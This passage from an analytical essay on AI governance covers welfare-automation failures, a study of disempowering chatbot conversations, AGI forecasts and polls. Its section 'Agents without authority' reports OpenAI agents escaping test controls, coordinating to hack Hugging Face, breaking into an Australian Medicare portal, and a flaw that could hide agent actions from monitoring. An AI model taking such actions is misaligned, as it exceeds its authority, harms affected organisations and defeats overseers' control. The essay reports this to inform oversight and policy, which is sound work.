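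The claimants could challenge the design of the SyRI law without waiting for the system to ruin someone's life, and the court struck the law down because of what it allowed. That makes SyRI the best example here of an institution acting before large-scale harm, although it still took about six years. The ruling didn't help the childcare parents, whose files went through a different system. Like most constitutional rights, Article 8 also mainly binds the state, not companies.

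All three systems are strong evidence of what governments do with automation. Software let a few officials make hundreds of thousands of decisions faster than courts or ombudsmen could correct them, and a more capable system would widen that gap. But the systems are no evidence that software will seek power for itself. Robodebt's central calculation was a division anyone could do by hand, and it had an effect only because the government was willing to act on the result.

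### What 1.5 million conversations show

People who choose to ask a chatbot whether to leave a husband or what to text a girlfriend can still lose some autonomy if they get used to letting it decide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone deeply values, they mostly graded a conversation's *potential* to disempower someone, from none to severe. They separately looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user saying they regretted following the AI's advice.

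| Type of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes things up | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user relies on the AI for moral judgment across the board | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

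The last column also includes cases where the potential was only moderate. In a sample this size, 0.048 percent is about 720 conversations and 0.018 percent is about 270. In some of these, users came to believe conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed, and cut off relationships or filed documents because of them. Other users sent messages the AI had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

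These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. The rates also vary widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some type of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. An assistant used mainly for companionship could have much higher rates than Claude's average.

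Sharma and colleagues also counted four conditions they expected to make distortion worse: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Distortion was generally more common where these conditions were stronger, though the study can't show that they caused it.

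Users often seem to like these conversations. Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, though users who showed signs of having acted against their own values were less pleased. A company that trains its models on quick ratings could therefore reward answers that people would later regret. In a separate test, however, one of Anthropic's models of user preferences neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such answers.

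Potential distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in the same ratings data, which cover more than 500,000 interactions. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics can't fully explain the trend. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. I wouldn't put much weight on the trend until someone finds it in a sample that doesn't depend on who chooses to leave a rating.

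Anthropic studied its own product and used its own models for the grading. Claude Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but this was a lenient check because the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as mild would count as agreement. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a low number. But two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, work elsewhere and had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they might be expected to look hard for the problem.

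Sharma and colleagues also studied each conversation by itself, so they could not detect cases where someone acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again. For this reason, they think their counts of actual harm are probably too low. They did not compare these users with people who asked a friend or a fortune-teller instead, and friends also tell people that their boyfriends are narcissists. The study does not measure gradual disempowerment in the economy or the state, but it does show that some people willingly hand over personal judgments and enjoy doing so, which would make a slow loss of autonomy harder to resist.

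Anthropic published its grading instructions so that others could repeat the study, but only AI companies have the conversations. Giving independent researchers access to them would raise the same privacy problem as letting regulators read agents' logs. Anthropic's method uses software to summarise the conversations without showing researchers the raw text. This protects users better than giving researchers the full conversations, but the company still controls both the data and the results.

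### Agents without authority

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. This supports the earlier concern that copies can coordinate quickly, at least when they share a task.

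The Australian case began when an internal OpenAI agent was given a much more ordinary task, researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and texts, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance programme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

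| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Victim knew | By 16 July | 11 September, a day after OpenAI's email |
| Public knew | 16 July of the attack, 21 July of OpenAI's role | 24 September |

Hugging Face itself found and disclosed the attack, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part five days later. Australians waited 97 days to hear about the Medicare portal. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the incident and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took 14 more to tell the public. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia looked at the message for almost 36 hours. When officials realised how much attention the case would get, the agency's security chief planned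 to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

Nobody is known to have lost a right in either incident. OpenAI told the government it had found no sign of access to patient records, but that claim rests largely on its own review. For comparison, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier breaches by ordinary hackers, including one in 2022 that exposed data on about 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five Australian government websites and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' systems, though Anthropic told the inquiry it knew of no case involving an Australian government site.

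The two incidents are fairly good evidence that a capable agent will sometimes exceed its authority to finish a task. The Medicare case is stronger evidence, since nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. Neither incident shows an agent seeking power for its own sake or resisting people who tried to stop it. Both involved internal models with weaker safeguards than the public versions, so we can learn more from them about how companies test AI than about the assistants people use at home.

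### What followed

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had first responded by pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety. The company restarted its largest planned run ten days later. In September, another research model got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October.

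Developers can fix known holes during a pause of a few weeks, but the September escape shows that this guarantees little. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI decided when to pause and when to resume, so outsiders had to rely on its claim that the work was done.

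In Australia, the disclosure led to a task force, an official review and questions from a parliamentary inquiry into AI. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, began his testimony on 6 October with an apology. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. It plans legislation in 2027 and a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) announces that Australia will require incident reports, but the recommendation it quotes is only that the government "consider" them. The government kept the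 review's findings secret, so the public can't judge whether the recommendations fit what went wrong.

OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, but also that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has tested whether the agent's actions were legal. One proposal is a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system, which would put the duty on the company without making the agent a legal person.

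The United States chose a voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September 2026 White House accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. On 3 December, officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date.

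One of the controls is meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which describes the summer's incidents well. None of the milestones CNA lists would require a company to tell people that its agents had entered their systems. No deadline had arrived by the time of the meeting, so there was no record of compliance to judge.

### Forecasts or harm?

Most of these institutions acted only after harm, and several were slow even then. Robodebt's planners had a legal warning before the first letter went out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the start of the behaviour to more than two months before the attack on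 Hugging Face. Outsiders have a limited view of that period because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Australia's AI Safety Institute is another exception, besides SyRI. The government set it up in early 2026, before the portal breach, which is the kind of preparation that forecasts are supposed to prompt. But such an office is of little use if other officials don't tell it about incidents, and nobody told the institute about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. One reason a ministerial aide gave for contacting it was that "we will get asked when they were advised".

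Australia's planned law is a response to a minor harm, and it may come before a serious one. People who favour waiting hope for this order of events, and in the worked example such an early warning would raise *q*, the chance that late action still works. But Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach, which gave this warning, might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. A legal deadline for reporting could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI waited, but not the 54 days before that, when the company didn't know what its agent had done.

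## Forecasts and opinion surveys

Whether the Medicare breach was an early warning depends on how soon AI systems could do something much worse. Anyone deciding when to introduce a safeguard has to rely on forecasts of that date, and the best-known ones range from 2028 to 2098.

### From 2028 to 2098

The earliest date here comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anyone can post predictions on the website Metaculus. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes its latest results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of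 a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record on short-range questions.

| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
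| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests and also assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 2047 |
| AI experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | For every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

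### Why the dates differ by decades

Much of the gap comes from definitions, since an AI system that replaces a company's programmers may still be unable to fix a boiler. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. People can also disagree about whether a milestone has already passed. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey in which 22.3 percent of 103 AI researchers thought AGI already existed, under a looser definition.

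The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said that its dates are based on AI progressing as fast as technically feasible, and acknowledged that it hadn't made this clear before. A long government pause could therefore delay the automated coder without proving the forecast wrong.

The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if most panelists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks is 80 percent likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80 percent, or roughly 40 percent. Under the same condition, the experts see a 25 percent chance of AGI before 2039, which makes the overall chance by then roughly 20 percent. Multiplying a group's medians is crude, but it gives the right scale. A legislature that planned for the median date of 2050 would be ignoring about a one in five chance of having 13 years or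 less.

The wording of a survey question can change the forecast date by half a century. The researchers' median dates for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and for when they could do every occupation, are 56 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. The results also depend on who replied. Only about 10 percent of the invited researchers did, and the survey team thinks people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

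Even forecasters who share a definition have to guess. The AI Futures Project's simplest model starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. The wait is then

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

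Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028. But if uplift is 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait is 44 months and the date moves to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo finds it striking that two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can do, give nearly the same date. I give this agreement less weight than he does, because the same few people guessed the inputs to all three methods and acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the biggest remaining difference between two of the project's forecasters is due to "vibes".

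### Tasks too short for the newest models

METR's time horizon is the closest thing this debate has to a measurement. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. On METR's software tasks, the horizon for 50 percent success was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later cut some recent values by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in a March 2026 evaluation.

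METR says time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails them, and it has too few of those for the best models. A model listed at "at least 16 hours" could therefore have a horizon of 17 hours or 60 hours.

The time horizon also depends on the success rate required. At 80 percent, Mythos Preview's horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes, and a welfare office would want a success rate far above that. The AI Futures Project also notes that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. The trend is good evidence that agents can work alone on software for much longer than they could two years ago, which makes break-ins like the one at Hugging Face more feasible. It is much weaker evidence about when agents could run a ministry.

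### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s and 1960s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years in the future. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts' predictions, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of "about twenty years away". The AI Impacts median of 2042 is also in that range, since it was 18 years away when the researchers gave it.

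The median date in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The wait therefore shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), which covers an older survey run in 2012 and 2013, reported even odds at around 2040 to 2050. That is close to several of today's medians, although a different group answered a different question.

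Forecasting panels have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given them 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. In spring 2026, the institute's experts predicted that the best 80 percent time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, but Mythos Preview had nearly reached that before the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

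Bolder forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who took its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The project estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in its scenario *AI 2027*. That scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

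None of this shows whose long-range forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI soon and people who expected it much later predicted that year's progress about equally well. Superforecasters earned their reputation on much shorter-range forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

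Asking AI systems for forecasts doesn't solve the problem yet. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones in tests about a year earlier. A government choosing a safeguard needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a coup is with and without audits of military AI.

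In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. When AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, 90 percent of their answers fell between 0 and 70 percent. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys. Counting them as 241 more experts would therefore count the same opinions again.

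### Few forecasts of lost liberty

The researchers' own median answer to that question rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024. The 2024 figure falls between the two threats in the worked example, where the case for waiting is strong at 5 percent and weak at 20 percent. But the question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how much of the 10 percent is for a loss of freedom that people would survive.

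The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes expert forecasts of how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. Overall, the median expert expected about the same number in 2040, but saw roughly a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies in the group would become authoritarian by then if AI progresses rapidly.

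The 25 percent figure is high for countries such as Germany and Canada, and it is some of the best available support for preparing now. But the published summary gives no matching figure for slow AI progress, so it doesn't show how much of the 25 percent comes from AI. An index of government would also miss a country that kept its elections while its officials approved whatever their AI systems recommended.

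*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks and found centralisation of power among the five most severe over the next five years. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from it above 10 percent, even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a bloodless coup that ended free elections could fall below both thresholds.

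Which milestone matters also depends on how people could lose their liberties. A secret loyalty could spread once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, so the relevant milestone is the automated coder. An economy that no longer needs people also requires machines that can do physical work, so the later milestones matter more. On these forecasts, a coup that relies on AI could become feasible within a few years, while full gradual disempowerment is probably further off, which supports working on coups first.

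### What voters say about the measures

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Its main question offered two visions. In the first, AI serves people and doesn't replace them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and privacy are protected, and companies are held accountable for harm. In the second, AI moves fast, the country avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80 percent to 10, and 73 percent of Trump voters chose it.

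The institute that sponsored the poll chose both descriptions, and the pairing favours the first vision. The first description combines several popular aims, while the second mentions no benefit of speed, such as new medicines or higher wages. The institute also endorses the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose principles the poll tested and whose website publishes the results. This interest doesn't make the respondents' answers false.

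Narrower questions about single principles are more useful. Eighty-three percent of respondents agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, and 69 percent agreed with the declaration's conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Nine percent disagreed with the prohibition, and about a fifth took neither side. The published summary gives no result on legal personhood.

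In a 2023 survey of American adults by the Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to other beings, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69 percent supported banning sentient AI and 63 percent supported banning AI smarter than humans. These answers are compatible, since someone can oppose creating a being and still think it should have rights once it exists. They suggest that the public leans towards prevention, with a large minority open to integration if prevention fails. However, the survey predates most of the AI agents people use today, and its question about rights concerned sentient AI, so it provides little evidence about support for letting an unconscious trading agent own property.

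In 2025, Gallup and a think tank that wants America to lead in AI asked adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI faster with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The think tank's aim gave it less reason to want this answer. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 63 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that humans would lose control of AI. Among people who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

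### What a majority can justify

Polls can show a legislature that voters would probably accept a measure, and support from both parties suggests that the next government might keep it. Polls can't show that the threat is real or that the measure would work. If 63 percent of people expect to lose control of AI, that is evidence of their fears. Most of them know less about the subject than the experts, whose own forecasts differ by decades.

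Majority support does not by itself justify taking away someone's liberty, since many civil liberties exist to protect people whom the majority dislikes. Strong support for off-switches is a decent reason to require them, because the burden falls mainly on companies, but the same level of support would not be a decent reason to read every user's AI logs.

Broad wording also hides disagreements about what a law should require. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83 percent of Americans favoured "regulating or slowing" AI development, a phrase that covers both a reporting requirement and a year-long pause. A more useful poll would describe one measure and its drawbacks. For example, pollsters could ask whether people would show identification to get a personhood credential before commenting on a proposed law, if this kept out most fake comments but also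 prevented some of their neighbours from commenting.
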